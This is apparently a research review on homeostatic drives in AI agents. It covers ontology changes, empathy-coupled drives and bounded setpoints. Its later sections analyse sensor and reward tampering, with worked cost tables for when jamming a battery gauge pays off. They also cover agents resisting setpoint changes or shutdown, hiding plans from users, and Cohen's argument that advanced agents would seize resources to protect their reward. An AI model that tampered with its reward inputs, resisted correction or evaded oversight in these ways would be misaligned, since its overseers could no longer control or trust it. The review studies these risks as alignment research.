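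This type of stress is a form of prediction error, so it isn't strictly an internal variable. After an ontology change, poor initial predictions of future reward could raise it even if nothing in the world or the agent's body had changed.

*Interoceptive Attention as Dynamic Homeostatic Prioritization in a Foraging Agent* (Grimbly et al., 2026) gives a simulated agent needs that are more like an animal's. The agent senses hunger, thirst and suffocation and has to survive for 60 steps. Across 12 layouts, an agent that concentrated its attention on its pressing needs survived 41 per cent of the time. An agent that spread its attention evenly survived less often (95 per cent confidence interval 16 to 24 per cent), and one that directed its attention wrongly did worse still. All three planned in the same way and had the same model of their bodies. The result is good evidence that it matters how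 well an agent senses its own needs, which experiments with perfect gauges don't test.

### Did any of them replace the ontology?

These experiments changed how sensors were connected, which label went with which image, how the world behaved, or where things were, but none replaced an agent's ontology.

| Experiment | What changed | What stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| Di Paolo; Santos and colleagues | Which side each light sensor served | The sensors and the neurons |
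| Man and colleagues | Which label went with which images | The images and the ten labels |
| Dulberg and colleagues | One internal variable, stuck at 20 | The grid and the four resources |
| Petrowski and Gašić | Where the food was | The 49 squares |
| Tiwari (pole test) | Gravity and the mass of the pole | The quantities that describe cart and pole |
| Grimbly et al. | The layout, between sets of trials | The types of need and the method of planning |

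Many of these agents have no world model to replace. The three-neuron robot turns light into movement without predicting anything. The agents built by Dulberg and colleagues and by Petrowski and Gašić store how good each action is, not what it will lead to. When the food moves in Petrowski and Gašić's experiment, the agent has to revise its values for squares it already knows, whereas an ontology change would remove the squares themselves.

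The experiments are relevant to what happens after such a change, when an agent has to relearn its plans and values. Di Paolo's robots are the best evidence that an internal standard can guide this relearning without anyone telling the agent what has gone wrong. But the robots took a long time to recover, and one with a nearly flat battery would not have had that long.

### A direct test

A direct test would change only the world model and keep the world, the body and the sensors the same. Suppose a delivery robot plans its route with a learned model of a building. The experimenter trains two models on the same recordings. One divides the building into rooms and doors, while the other learns its own states, which have no names and don't correspond one-to-one with rooms. Both should predict the battery gauge readings and camera images about equally well, because otherwise any change in behaviour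 could come from a difference in model accuracy. Halfway through the test, the experimenter replaces the room model with the other one.

Different robots would have different goals:

| Goal | What should happen when the model changes |
|---|---|
| Keep the gauge reading near 80 | The goal needs no translation |
| Keep a red sign in the camera's view | The goal needs no translation, although it isn't internal |
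| Stay in room 12 | The result depends on the translation map |
| Keep the *estimated* charge near 80, where the estimate combines the gauge with the model's prediction | The drive may jump although the gauge reading hasn't changed |

The main measurement would be how much worse the robot's chosen plan turns out than the best plan available. If learning is turned off for the first trials after the replacement, this loss shows whether the goal still leads the robot to good plans. Once learning is back on, the time the loss takes to return to its old level shows how much the robot had to relearn. A separate meter that the robot can't read should record the battery's actual charge.

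The experimenter must score each robot on its own goal. The corridor with the misplaced charger would be an unfair test, because it would score a robot whose goal is about position on how well it keeps its battery charged. The experimenter should also repeat the test with many pairs of models, since a translation map could work well for one pair by luck.

Two control groups would help explain the results. In one, the robot swaps its room model for a copy that labels the same rooms differently. This would show how much disruption comes from losing stored values. In the other, the robot keeps its model and the experimenter moves the chargers, as in the older experiments. A robot could adapt well to moved chargers but badly to a change in its ontology, or the reverse.

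The case for internal drives depends most on the comparison between the gauge and the camera. If goals based on each survive equally well, grounding a goal in the body does not make it more stable. If the room goal also survives with an automatically built translation map, internal grounding has little practical advantage in buildings of that size.

A harder version would let the robot revise its ontology while it works, with no clear moment of replacement. The experimenter could also attach a trailer with its own battery, train the new model to treat robot and trailer as one object, and see whether the robot starts to count the trailer's charge as its own.

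## Do goals that reach beyond the agent's body survive too?

A robot that only keeps its own battery charged is of little use to people who want it to deliver parcels or look after patients. Several researchers hope to build such goals on top of internal drives, so that an agent that maintains itself will also look after others. Whether the added goal is as stable as the drive depends on how the two are connected.

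If the robot delivers parcels only because it gets to recharge afterwards, delivering is a subgoal. It lasts only as long as the robot's world model predicts that delivering leads to recharging. A designer can make a goal about others more secure by writing it into the drive, but the drive then has to refer to something outside the agent's body.

### A robot that feels what others feel

In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, Man and Damasio (2019) argue that an intelligent agent should have self-preservation as its own "meta-goal", as living things do. They propose building robots from soft materials with embedded sensors, so that a robot could detect a cut in its own skin. Neural networks would link these internal signals to what the robot sees and hears. The robot's sense of its own condition would then guide its behaviour as feelings guide an animal's.

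They expect such a robot to treat people well if it also has empathy. In remarks quoted in Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level*, they call for an "obligatory link between its feelings and those of others" and suggest two rules for robots, to feel good and to feel empathy. The designer would build this link in, so the robot would not have to work out that caring is in its interest.

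Yoshida and Man (2024), in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, tested a simple version of this link. They based their first simulation on experiments in which capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh. One agent, the Possessor, has food, and the other, the Partner, can only wait. Each has an energy level that is either high or low. A high level drops to low with probability 0.1 per step and stays there until the agent eats. At each step, the Possessor either eats or passes food to the Partner. If either agent stays low for ten steps in a row, the run ends for both.

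The Possessor's own drive is about 0.05 when its energy is high and 3 when it is low. In the coupled versions, half of the Partner's drive is added:

D = D_possessor + 0.5 × D_partner

A hungry Partner therefore adds about 1.5 to the Possessor's drive. A well-fed Possessor should pass the food, because passing removes nearly all of that and adds only about 0.3 on average, from a one-in-ten chance of becoming hungry itself. If both are hungry, the Possessor should eat first, because eating reduces the drive twice as much as passing.

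Yoshida and Man compared four conditions, with 20 training runs of each:

| Condition | Can the Possessor see the Partner's energy? | Does the Partner's drive count? | Does the Possessor share? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | No | Rarely |
| Cognitive empathy | Yes | No | Rarely |
| Affective empathy | No | Yes | Often, hungry Partner or not |
| Full empathy | Yes | Yes | Mostly when the Partner is hungry |

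Seeing that the Partner was starving made no difference unless the Partner's hunger also raised the Possessor's drive. The same pattern appeared when the Possessor had to carry food along a row of five squares and when both agents moved freely in a field. In the field, an agent sometimes had an accident that left it unable to move until the other brought it food. Only coupled agents learned to rescue each other.

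In *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, Sanyal (2026) found the same with a different type of agent, which plans by predicting its own internal state. Helping stopped when Sanyal switched the coupling off or shuffled the partner. In a one-step version, the agent switched from eating to passing only when the coupling strength reached about 0.91. Coupling did not guarantee a rescue when the agents used energy faster.

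These experiments show that a designer can make an agent help another by adding the other agent's needs to its drive. This is not surprising, since the formula rewards exactly that. The more informative finding is that knowing about the other agent's need had no effect when that need was not part of the drive.

### Who counts as another?

In the first experiments, the simulation gave the Possessor the Partner's true energy level, which a real robot would have to infer. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* then replaces this direct access with an outward "expression", a list of five numbers that each agent's body produces from its energy level. The Possessor learns a decoder that estimates its own energy from its own expression, then applies that decoder to the Partner's expression.

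On the row of squares, pairs with a trained decoder survived about 2,150 steps under affective empathy and 2,600 to 2,800 under full empathy. Pairs in which the Possessor only observed the Partner survived about 350. But pairs under affective empathy with an untrained decoder, whose output was a random function of the expression, survived about 1,630 steps. Helpful behaviour is therefore weak evidence that the drive tracks the other agent's need accurately.

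The decoder works because both agents produce expressions in exactly the same way. If a robot whose warning light comes on at 20 per cent charge meets one whose light comes on at 50 per cent, it will treat the other's half-full battery as nearly empty. An engineer can correct this with a calibration curve, but only after recognising that the two robots have different bodies.

A change of ontology causes a harder problem, because the robot's world model determines how many others it counts. Suppose the robot has a charge deficit of 2 and can give one unit to a lifting machine with a deficit of 4. If drive is the squared deficit, giving the unit raises the robot's own drive by 5 and lowers the machine's by 7. The robot counts only half of the machine's drive, so the benefit is 3.5 and it keeps the unit. It then adopts a model in which the machine is two robots that share a battery, although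 neither battery has changed. It now counts half the drive of each, so the benefit rises to 7 and it gives the unit away.

A goal about another's body also depends on where that body ends. If a patient has a pacemaker, a care robot has to treat the pacemaker's battery either as part of the patient or as equipment. The robot doesn't face this choice with its own battery gauge, as long as one gauge is wired to one input. For other bodies, someone has to supply a translation map from the new ontology to the old one, or a new rule for who counts.

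A designer could also feed the other machine's reading to the robot, for example by having the lifting machine broadcast its charge by radio. A drive over that signal would still be defined after an ontology change, as a goal over camera images would be. But the drive would cover only machines with transmitters, so the robot would have no reason to help a stranded machine that lacked one.

A partner with a deficit gives the robot an incentive to stop counting it, just as the power drill that needs charging does. At a weight of 0.5, a partner with a deficit of 6 adds 18 to the drive. If the robot revises its model so that this partner no longer counts as an "other", the drive falls by 18, as it would if the partner had recharged completely. The same happens if the partner dies and drops out of the sum. Avoiding a reward for either change requires a list of partners that doesn't depend on the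 world model.

### Care that follows from vulnerability

In *The Contingencies of Physical Embodiment Allow for Open-Endedness and Care*, Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025) hope that care can develop without a designer adding it. They start from two conditions from the philosopher Martin Heidegger. First, the agent is part of its environment, so events can damage its sensors, its limbs or the hardware that chooses its actions. Second, unless the agent spends energy to avoid death, it drifts towards it, where death means a state that no action can leave.

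Such an agent needs to stay out of fatal states for as long as possible. Christov-Moore and colleagues argue that the best general way to do this is to keep many options open. They measure this as *empowerment*, the influence of an agent's actions on future states. When each action has only one possible outcome, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach in a given time. A robot that can reach eight states has log₂ 8 = 3 bits of empowerment, while a dead robot, which can reach only one, has 0 bits.

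An agent has reason to care about others because agents can often gain options by pooling resources and sharing information. A mortal agent can also further its goals beyond its own death by supporting others who will outlive it. Christov-Moore and colleagues suggest that the "self" an agent maintains could expand in this way to include other agents. This is still a research programme, and they have not yet run their planned simulations.

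They acknowledge that empowerment can also work against others. An agent can gain options by forcing another to serve it, which reduces the other agent's options. They say the outcome will depend heavily on the environment and the agents' bodies.

This kind of care depends on a belief about the world. Suppose a robot spends charge bringing supplies to a technician because its model predicts that only she can replace its worn battery. The trip raises its deficit from 3 to 4, and its drive from 9 to 16. Without the technician, it expects a deficit of 8 and a drive of 64, so it helps. Then it learns a better model, in which a machine at the depot can replace the battery. The trip would now raise its drive by 7 with no benefit. Because its charge goal has not changed, the robot stops helping.

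If the robot really depends on people, a better world model will still include that dependence, and the robot's care for them will last. Robots currently need people for electricity, spare parts and repairs. But Christov-Moore and colleagues want agents that can maintain themselves, and each step toward that removes a reason for the agent to care about its helpers. The argument also assumes that the agent is mortal, which is much less true of an agent that discovers it can be restored from a backup.

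Empowerment can change with the ontology. Suppose a robot can reach eight states by going to a storeroom and four by going to a ward, so it prefers the storeroom. A finer model divides each ward state into four, according to what the robot has helped the patient to do. The robot can now reach 16 states by going to the ward, so it prefers the ward, although its powers haven't changed. A coarser model could reverse the preference again. Measuring influence over sensor readings instead of states would avoid this, but the number of possible readings doesn't measure the patient's welfare.

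The experiments with coupled drives don't fairly test the proposal by Christov-Moore and colleagues. Uncoupled Possessors didn't share, even though the run ended for them too if the Partner starved. But Yoshida and Man rewarded the *fall* in drive, so a well-fed agent lost no reward when the run ended. A fair test would give the agent a strong reason to stay alive, make its survival depend on another agent, and later remove that dependence to see whether it keeps helping.

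### Can a learned concern outlive its origin?

People often keep caring about a friend who is no longer useful to them. An artificial agent might do something similar, because it usually plans with a *value function*, a learned estimate of future reward that can differ from the reward itself.

In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), Steven Byrnes gives the example of an addictive drug that many people avoid because they don't want to become addicted, even though the brain's reward system would respond strongly to it. Some people with alcoholism take disulfiram, which makes drinking unpleasant, and Byrnes describes this as editing their reward function to agree with their value function.

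A robot that learned to value its technician while it needed her might therefore go on valuing her when it no longer does. However, this concern would be less stable than the drive, because learned values don't carry over to a new ontology by themselves. If the robot relearns its values from its charge alone, it will learn to value the depot machine instead.

Byrnes also warns against inferring real concern from cooperation that benefits the agent. Benefiting from cooperation in 95 per cent of situations does not make an agent cooperate in the other 5 per cent. He thinks most people act kindly in those cases because something in the human reward function makes kindness attractive in itself, though nobody yet knows how it works. If he is right, human kindness evolved through something closer to Man and Damasio's built-in link than to care that develops from self-interest.

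### Rewards from another person's body

*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) proposes a more direct approach, in which agents learn from *grounded* rewards. These are measured consequences of an agent's actions, rather than an expert's opinion of those actions. If a user asks a health assistant to improve her fitness, the reward might combine her heart rate, hours of sleep and step count, so the agent would be regulating readings from someone else's body.

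A neural network would choose and combine the signals to suit the user's goal. The user would also report how satisfied she was, and this feedback would adjust the network over time. Silver and Sutton describe this as two levels of optimisation, with the user's feedback as the top-level goal and the measured signals below it.

They also expect agents to replace inherited ways of thinking. An agent trained on human thought from 5,000 years ago might explain a physical problem by animism, they write, and one trained on thought from 300 years ago might use Newtonian mechanics. They think an agent needs real observations to move beyond such ideas. Their rewards suit this goal fairly well, because a reward computed from heart-rate readings remains defined whether the agent's new model describes the heart as a pump or as a network of cells.

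But the reading can stop reflecting what the user wants to improve. Beta blockers lower resting heart rate without making anyone fitter. If the user lends her tracker to her brother, the agent starts to improve his fitness. In both cases, only the user or someone who understands her purpose can tell that something has gone wrong.

Silver and Sutton answer that feedback could let the agent notice signs of human concern and change its reward before much harm was done, although they concede that this doesn't guarantee perfect alignment. After an ontology change, the user's reactions would also provide fresh evidence of what she wants, which a translation map does not.

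Byrnes objects that a capable agent would plan around the correction. It could earn more reward by forcing the user to exercise endlessly and preventing her from switching the agent off, or by strapping the tracker to a paint shaker. If the agent foresees that the user will object, it has a reason to hide what it is doing. Feedback given after a plan has succeeded may come too late, since the plan may have been to take control of the feedback. His objection applies mainly to agents that can outwit their users. He agrees that watching for bad behaviour and then changing the reward works well for weaker agents.

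### Do bounded drives make agents safer?

Unlike most goals in AI, a drive with a setpoint can be satisfied. An agent that wants 100 paperclips can stop once it has them, while one that wants as many as possible always has a reason to make more. Roland Pihlakas argues for such drives in *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment*, and has also developed safety benchmarks around them with Joel Pyykkö.

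Pihlakas proposes giving each agent several such goals and penalising the squared deviation from each target. An agent that lacks 10 units of drink has the same total shortage as one that lacks 5 units each of food and drink. Squaring each shortage before adding them gives the first agent a penalty of 100 and the second a penalty of 50, so an agent can't make up for having no drink by eating more. The designer can include safety targets in the same sum, such as harming nobody and leaving the surroundings undisturbed, which gives the agent goals outside its body alongside its bodily ones.

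These goals still need translating. "Harming nobody" depends on what counts as a person and as harm, and the sum depends on how the ontology divides things up. A group that is 10 units short contributes 100 if the agent treats it as one item, but only 10 if a new model treats it as ten people who are each one unit short. One open problem Pihlakas lists is a related error in which an agent splits one large deviation into many small ones and so underestimates it.

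A bounded goal also doesn't limit the effort an agent may put into securing it. Suppose a robot's charge averages 80 per cent, its setpoint, but swings between 70 and 90 because other machines use the same charger. Its squared deviation reaches 100 at either end of that range. If it drove the other machines away, it could hold its charge between 79 and 81, where the squared deviation is at most 1. A robot that looks ahead can nearly always gain a little more security in this way.

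Pihlakas grants that money and protection against future risks can remain unbounded goals, and recommends giving them diminishing returns. He adds that an agent whose targets may change has little reason to plan far ahead. A short horizon does help, since with a discount factor of 0.9, a deviation 50 steps away counts for about half a per cent as much as an immediate one. But a robot that discounts the future this way would also neglect slow damage to its battery, and a care robot would neglect a patient's health next year.

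### Is self-maintenance itself a dangerous goal?

*add feelings to ai to achieve general intelligence* (2019), a post on the blog SelfAwarePatterns, objects to Man and Damasio's proposal, arguing that AI is less worrying without a survival instinct and that giving machines one would seem to "open the door" to the dangers that come with it.

Almost any goal gives an agent some reason to protect itself, since a robot that has been switched off can't deliver parcels. But a robot that protects itself only so that it can deliver parcels would accept being scrapped if its replacement delivered more of them, while a robot whose goal is to maintain itself would not.

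The stability of internal drives strengthens this objection. After an ontology change, a robot's goal of keeping its battery charged needs no translation, but its goal of protecting patients may need a new account of who they are and what harms them. If that translation fails, the robot will still protect its battery but will no longer have a reason to protect anyone else.

Man and Damasio accept that a self-protecting robot could be dangerous, and they propose empathy as a safeguard. Science News calls this "a bit optimistic". The safeguard would work only if the empathetic part of the drive survived as reliably as the selfish part, and the examples of the lifting machine and the pacemaker show why it might not.

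Christov-Moore and colleagues reply that robots will have to deal with damage, wear and limited energy whether or not anyone gives them a drive to do so. They argue that an agent that has been shielded from these problems may be bad at looking after itself and unable to understand why others need care. This is a good reason to have robots monitor their own condition, but a weaker reason to make survival their goal, because a robot can report an overheating motor and let a person decide what to do.

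Pihlakas makes the stronger claim that agents with bounded drives will accept being corrected or switched off, because once they reach their targets they have little to gain by resisting. Whether this is true depends on how the designer turns the drive into a reward. If the reward is the fall in drive, as in Keramati and Gutkin, a robot at its setpoint can expect no further gain, so it loses nothing by being switched off. With a deficit of 6, the same robot could still gain up to 36 by recharging, so it has a reason to resist until it is full. If the reward at each step is instead minus the squared deviation, and stops at shutdown, the robot would usually prefer to be switched off because that ends the negative rewards. Such a reward can favour running flat for the same reason.

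Neither reward makes the robot value survival for its own sake. A designer who wants the robot to do so has to add a penalty for shutting down. If the penalty is large enough, even a fully charged robot has a reason to keep people away from its off switch.

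## Would the agent have reason to tamper with its internal sensors?

A goal over readings keeps its value under every world model because its utility function takes only readings as input. For the same reason, how the readings arise doesn't affect a plan's score. Two plans that lead to the same readings with the same probabilities score the same, even if one fills the battery and the other jams the gauge at "full".

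A robot whose goal is to keep its battery gauge at a setpoint will often score better by jamming the gauge there than by recharging. A robot that does useful work has to leave the charger, drive back and wait its turn, so its gauge is below the setpoint most of the time. De Blanc rejected goals defined over sensor inputs partly because an agent may try to manipulate those inputs.

To remove the motive to tamper, a designer needs a goal that prefers a full battery to an empty one with the same reading. But such a goal has to refer to something besides the readings, so it may need translating when the world model changes.

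One partial solution is to score the agent's actions as well as its readings, since the set of possible actions doesn't depend on the world model either. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) show in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* that if some fixed policy reliably does the task, a suitable scoring rule exists, which rewards the agent only while it follows that policy. But they point out that a designer who knew the policy could usually just install it.

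### The delusion box

The standard model of sensor tampering is the *delusion box*, which Ring and Orseau introduced in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011). The box represents any mechanism that lets an agent rewrite its observations just before it receives them. At each step, the agent chooses an ordinary action and a program, which the box applies to whatever the world sends. The initial program changes nothing. Ring and Orseau ask what four idealised agents, all based on AIXI, would do once they had learned about the box.

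Their reinforcement-learning agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 as part of each observation. It programs the box to show a reward of 1 for ever. It doesn't even have to be certain that the box exists. Let P be the probability it gives to the box, and r̄ the average reward it would get without using it. Using the box is worth at least P, because it pays 1 if the box is there. Leaving the box alone is worth at most

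P · r̄ + (1 − P) · 1

which generously assumes a perfect reward in a world without a box. Using the box is better once P is greater than 1/(2 − r̄). If a robot's reward is its charge as a fraction of a full battery, and honest work keeps that at 0.8 on average, the robot will use the box by the time it is about 83 per cent sure that there is one.

The goal-seeking agent gets a single payoff when its observations satisfy a goal, and the payoff halves with each step of delay. It uses the box if faking those observations is faster. If it needs ten steps to see a full gauge honestly and seven to fake one, the payoff from faking is eight times as large. The agent would then choose faking over a certain honest success if faking had more than a one in eight chance of working.

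The prediction-seeking agent scores a point for each observation it predicts correctly, so it makes the box produce a sequence it can always predict. This is another reason not to follow Candia-Rivera in treating prediction error as an internal variable, since an agent can keep that error low by blocking its observations of the world.

Only the knowledge-seeking agent leaves the box alone most of the time. It tries to rule out as many hypotheses about the world as it can, and observations it wrote itself don't help it do that. Ring and Orseau suggest that this agent may be the best basis for general AI. But it is not much use to a designer who wants a battery kept charged, because it cares about its battery only as a means to further learning. An agent driven by a gauge reading is much more like the reinforcement-learning agent.

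### Where a faked gauge fits

Suppose a robot's battery charge is 30 and its setpoint is 80, so its deficit is 50. It can bring the deficit to zero by charging the battery to 80, making the gauge show 80, or changing the setpoint to 30.

Everitt and colleagues classify the two dishonest methods differently. Changing the setpoint is *reward function tampering*, because the setpoint is part of the program that turns readings into reward. Faking the gauge is *input tampering*, because the program stays the same but receives false information. Their example of input tampering is a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver. The bug lets it appear to be at its destination, so it stops driving.

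A remedy for one type of tampering may not prevent the other. Suppose the robot judges every plan by its current reward function, a method that Everitt and colleagues call *current-RF optimization*. Lowering the setpoint to 30 then achieves nothing, because the robot compares the predicted reading of 30 with its present setpoint of 80 and still finds a deficit of 50. But it would rate jamming the gauge highly, because the predicted reading of 80 matches that setpoint.

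This method can also make a robot too protective of its setpoint. If the robot takes into account that its future setpoint will guide its future choices, it has a reason to stop anyone from changing the setpoint. That includes a technician who wants to lower it after installing a processor that fails at a lower temperature. Everitt and colleagues describe a variant that ignores such changes when it plans, so it neither seeks nor resists them.

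Input tampering is hard to define by looking at the hardware alone. Everitt and colleagues count a change as tampering if it takes the relationship between the reading and the relevant facts outside the range the designer intended. A robot with an ageing battery may need permission to adjust its gauge's calibration curve, but the same permission lets it make an empty battery show 80.

### Does running flat deter the agent?

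A natural reply is that tampering harms an agent that has a body. A robot that fakes its battery reading and stops visiting the charger will run out of power.

The strength of this deterrent depends on how far ahead the robot plans. Suppose the setpoint is a full battery, and the robot tries to minimize its total deficit. If it charges normally and leaves the gauge alone, its deficit averages 20 points per step. If it jams the gauge at full and stops charging, the measured deficit is 0 until the battery runs out after 10 steps. Each step after that counts as a deficit of 100.

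Over N steps, honest upkeep costs 20N. For N above 10, tampering costs 100(N − 10). The two are equal at 12.5 steps.

| Steps planned ahead | Honest upkeep | Jam the gauge, stop charging | The same, but scoring stops at shutdown | Jam the gauge, recharge by the clock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 200 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 12 | 240 | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| 13 | 260 | 300 | 0 | 0 |
| 30 | 600 | 2,000 | 0 | 0 |

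If each step after shutdown carries a penalty of 100, the prospect of running flat deters a robot from tampering if it plans at least 13 steps ahead. Discounting weakens this deterrent, as a short horizon does. Over an endless run with discount factor γ, the total penalty is 20/(1 − γ) for honest upkeep and 100γ¹⁰/(1 − γ) for tampering, so tampering has the lower penalty if γ is below about 0.85.

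The deterrent also depends on the designer adding a rule that counts missing readings as a deficit of 100, because a jammed gauge shows "full" until it loses power and then shows nothing. This rule is much like the ones Wyeth and Hutter compare for histories that stop. Without it, scoring ends at shutdown and tampering carries no penalty at any horizon.

Keramati and Gutkin's reward doesn't supply the missing penalty either. Under it, a shutdown counts as staying at the last deviation forever, and that deviation is zero if the robot has jammed the gauge at its setpoint.

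#### Recharging without the gauge

A more capable robot can avoid the shutdown by jamming the gauge and still visiting the charger on a fixed schedule, say every eight steps. The battery never runs out and the deficit always reads 0, so tampering is the better choice at every horizon.

The robot still charges its battery, but now only enough to avoid shutting down. The designer might not mind, unless they chose a high setpoint so that the robot would have a reserve for emergencies, which it no longer has a reason to keep.

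A clock is also less reliable than a gauge, because a cold day or a heavy load can drain the battery early. If recharging by the clock leaves a 1 per cent chance of running flat at each step, the expected loss over 30 steps is about 423, still less than the 600 for honest upkeep. At 2 per cent, it rises to about 773, and honest upkeep becomes the better plan.

Everitt and colleagues make the same point in general terms. An agent that shares its observations with its reward function may need them to be accurate, which weakens its motive to corrupt them. If the two have separate observations, the agent can corrupt the reward function's observations while keeping its own intact.

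This complicates the advice to give a robot several independent ways of measuring its charge. If all the measurements feed the drive, the robot has to fake all of them. But if only the gauge feeds the drive and the robot can also judge its charge from how sluggish its motors are, it can jam the gauge and use the motors to decide when to recharge.

#### A tamperer that wants to survive

Ring and Orseau reach a similar result for agents that can die. Here the agent's program is stored in the world, where other things can overwrite it. In the simple case they consider, the program is either intact or replaced by a "simpleton" that always does the same thing and gets no reward. The box can fake the agent's reward, but the agent still receives true information about the world.

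The best such agent sets its reward to 1 and then gets that reward for exactly as long as its program stays intact. Its mortality therefore gives it a reason to protect itself but not to stop tampering, and it behaves just like an agent whose only goal is to survive.

The goal-seeking agent has a harder choice, because its fake observations replace the true ones, so it can't detect danger. Ring and Orseau suggest that it may first look for a safe state, by hiding, removing threats or negotiating, and then use the delusion box. If it can't find one, it may pursue its goal honestly. A robot with only one sensor would be in this position, but most robots have a camera and a clock as well as a battery gauge.

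### Do better world models raise the risk?

An agent can plan to tamper with a sensor only if its world model represents the sensor as something it can change. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) gives the example of an agent that gets a reward of 1 for winning at chess and −1 for losing. A moderately intelligent agent tries to win, but a sufficiently intelligent one realises that it can modify its sensors to report the maximum reward every time.

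They write the observed reward as r = d(ř), where ř is the reward warranted by the true state of the world and d is any change to the signal on its way to the agent. Normally d leaves the signal unchanged. For a battery, ř corresponds to the charge and r to the reading. An agent that models the two as one quantity cannot plan to change the reading without changing the charge.

A change of world model can leave an agent's goal intact and still reveal a way to fake its fulfilment. Suppose a delivery robot's goal is to keep its charge reading near 80, and its first model treats charge as a number that rises at chargers and falls elsewhere. If the robot then adopts a finer model that includes its own wiring, the goal needs no translation. But the robot can now plan to fake the reading by shorting two pins on the gauge's connector, which it could not have planned with the old model.

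How much the risk rises depends on what else the new model includes. Suppose the robot plans 30 steps ahead and each step after shutdown counts as 100:

| What the robot's model includes | What the robot has reason to do |
|---|---|
| No way to alter the gauge | Keep the battery charged |
| A way to jam the gauge, but not the shutdown that follows | Jam the gauge and run flat |
| The shutdown as well, but no way to time recharging without the gauge | Keep the battery charged |
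| A reliable way to time recharging without the gauge | Jam the gauge and recharge by the clock |

The body therefore works as a deterrent only for a robot that knows enough to foresee the shutdown but not enough to avoid it.

A designer may be able to keep the gauge out of the agent's world model in a narrow setting. In *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Michael Cohen expects that an agent that has only ever seen chess boards would strongly favour the hypothesis that its reward comes from winning. The rival hypothesis, that the reward comes from a memory cell in a computer, also has to describe a whole physical world. But an agent that works in the physical world already has to model that world, so including the memory cell adds little to its model.

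In the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen says that designers can give an agent the rules of chess but have no program for the real world, so the agent has to learn its own model. A robot with bodily drives has a further reason to learn about its gauge, because it needs to recognise when the gauge is faulty. Learning how the gauge can fail also teaches the robot how to make it fail.

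How far ahead an agent plans also matters. In a simulation in *AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016), an agent was searching a maze for a reward dispenser. It abandoned the search once a tile that would let it fake its observations came within its planning horizon of six steps.

### Would a tampering agent be harmless?

A robot with a jammed gauge could still cause trouble. Ring and Orseau compare their reinforcement-learning agent to a human drug user, but note that the agent keeps its ability to reason and to receive information about the world.

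*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues that a sufficiently advanced agent would keep acting to control its reward. *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, an article by Cohen and Hutter in The Conversation, explains the argument with a thought experiment. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that measures how good the world is. A camera shows the number to an agent, which chooses actions to increase it.

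All the agent's past rewards have matched both the number on the box and the number the camera saw, so its experience supports two hypotheses about which number determines the reward. It can test them by putting a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward then matches the paper, so the agent rejects the box hypothesis and concentrates on what the camera sees. No observation could have led it to the opposite conclusion, because its reward always comes through the camera.

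When a designer defines a drive over a gauge reading, the agent's reward depends on the reading rather than on what the gauge measures. The agent only needs to discover how to control the reading, not that its reward follows the reading.

Cohen and Hutter then argue that the agent would compete with people for all the usable energy on Earth. Its goal is for the camera to register a 1 forever, but an asteroid, a cosmic ray or a person could always interfere, and more energy can always reduce that risk a little. A robot with a jammed gauge would have the same reason to guard its gauge, and would also need to guard its battery and chargers.

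Bounded drives don't remove this motive, since a robot can nearly always make a fake signal, like a real charge, a little more secure. Suppose a fake signal has a 1 per cent chance of failing at each step, and every step after a failure counts as 100:

| Chance of failure per step | Expected cost over 30 steps |
|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 423 |
| 0.1 per cent | 46 |
| 0.01 per cent | 5 |
| 0.001 per cent | Less than 1 |

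An agent that loses no points for effort would make every one of these improvements. If it lost 10 points for the effort of each tenfold reduction in risk, it would make the first two and stop, because the third would save it only about 4. The conclusion that an agent would want all the available energy therefore depends on the agent having a very long horizon and losing few or no points for effort.

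The argument also requires the agent to be good at forming hypotheses, to test them rationally, and to lose little by testing them. The agent must have a way to intervene and be able to beat people who try to stop it. In the essay, Cohen defends each assumption but doesn't expect AI at merely human level to pose this danger, except by helping to build something more capable. A household robot that jams its gauge is much more likely to stop moving than to build defenses.

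Cohen notes that a short planning horizon makes the experiment with the paper less attractive, because the agent has less time to benefit from what it learns. For a robot with a battery, a short horizon therefore weakens the motive to search for a way to tamper or to protect a fake signal for years, but it strengthens the motive to use an easy method the robot already knows.

### Do trained agents want their reward?

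The agents discussed so far choose plans according to the readings or rewards they expect. Alex Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that trained agents need not work this way. On his view, reward changes an agent during training by strengthening the computations that led to the reward, so an agent can earn a lot of reward without valuing it.

Turner's example is an agent that puts away rubbish while a person presses a button to reward it. The reward strengthens computations such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. Later, the agent learns that the button causes the reward. It has no particular motive to press the button, since it has never earned a reward by thinking about it. It may even have a motive not to, because it can foresee that doing so would train it to press the button again and leave the rubbish on the floor.

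A robot trained on a battery drive could develop in the same way. If reward has strengthened its tendency to find chargers and dock, it may end up wanting to dock. If it then learns that it can jam its gauge, doing so won't bring it any closer to a charger.

Training selects agents that get a lot of reward, but it need not produce agents that want reward. Turner points out that evolution selected people for passing on their genes, yet most people don't make that their main goal. In training, a robot that wants to dock and one that wants a high reading do equally well as long as the gauge works, so selection alone doesn't favour either.

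Turner's argument doesn't refute Ring and Orseau's, because the two concern different kinds of agent. Turner discusses *model-free policy gradient* methods, which adjust an agent's behaviour directly instead of having it search through predicted outcomes, and he grants that AIXI would maximise its reward. Some homeostatic agents resemble AIXI in this respect. Sanyal's agent, for example, plans by predicting its own internal state. If such an agent could predict the effect of tampering with its internal sensor, it could prefer that plan without ever having been rewarded for tampering.

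Cohen replies that an agent can't be good at earning reward in general without trying to. Suppose an agent plays a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, it has to use its early attempts at each game to find out what produces reward, and then do more of that. Cohen expects it to discover that the same strategy works elsewhere. Turner agrees that a broad range of training tasks may strengthen thinking about reward, but points out that each task also strengthens the activities that earn it.

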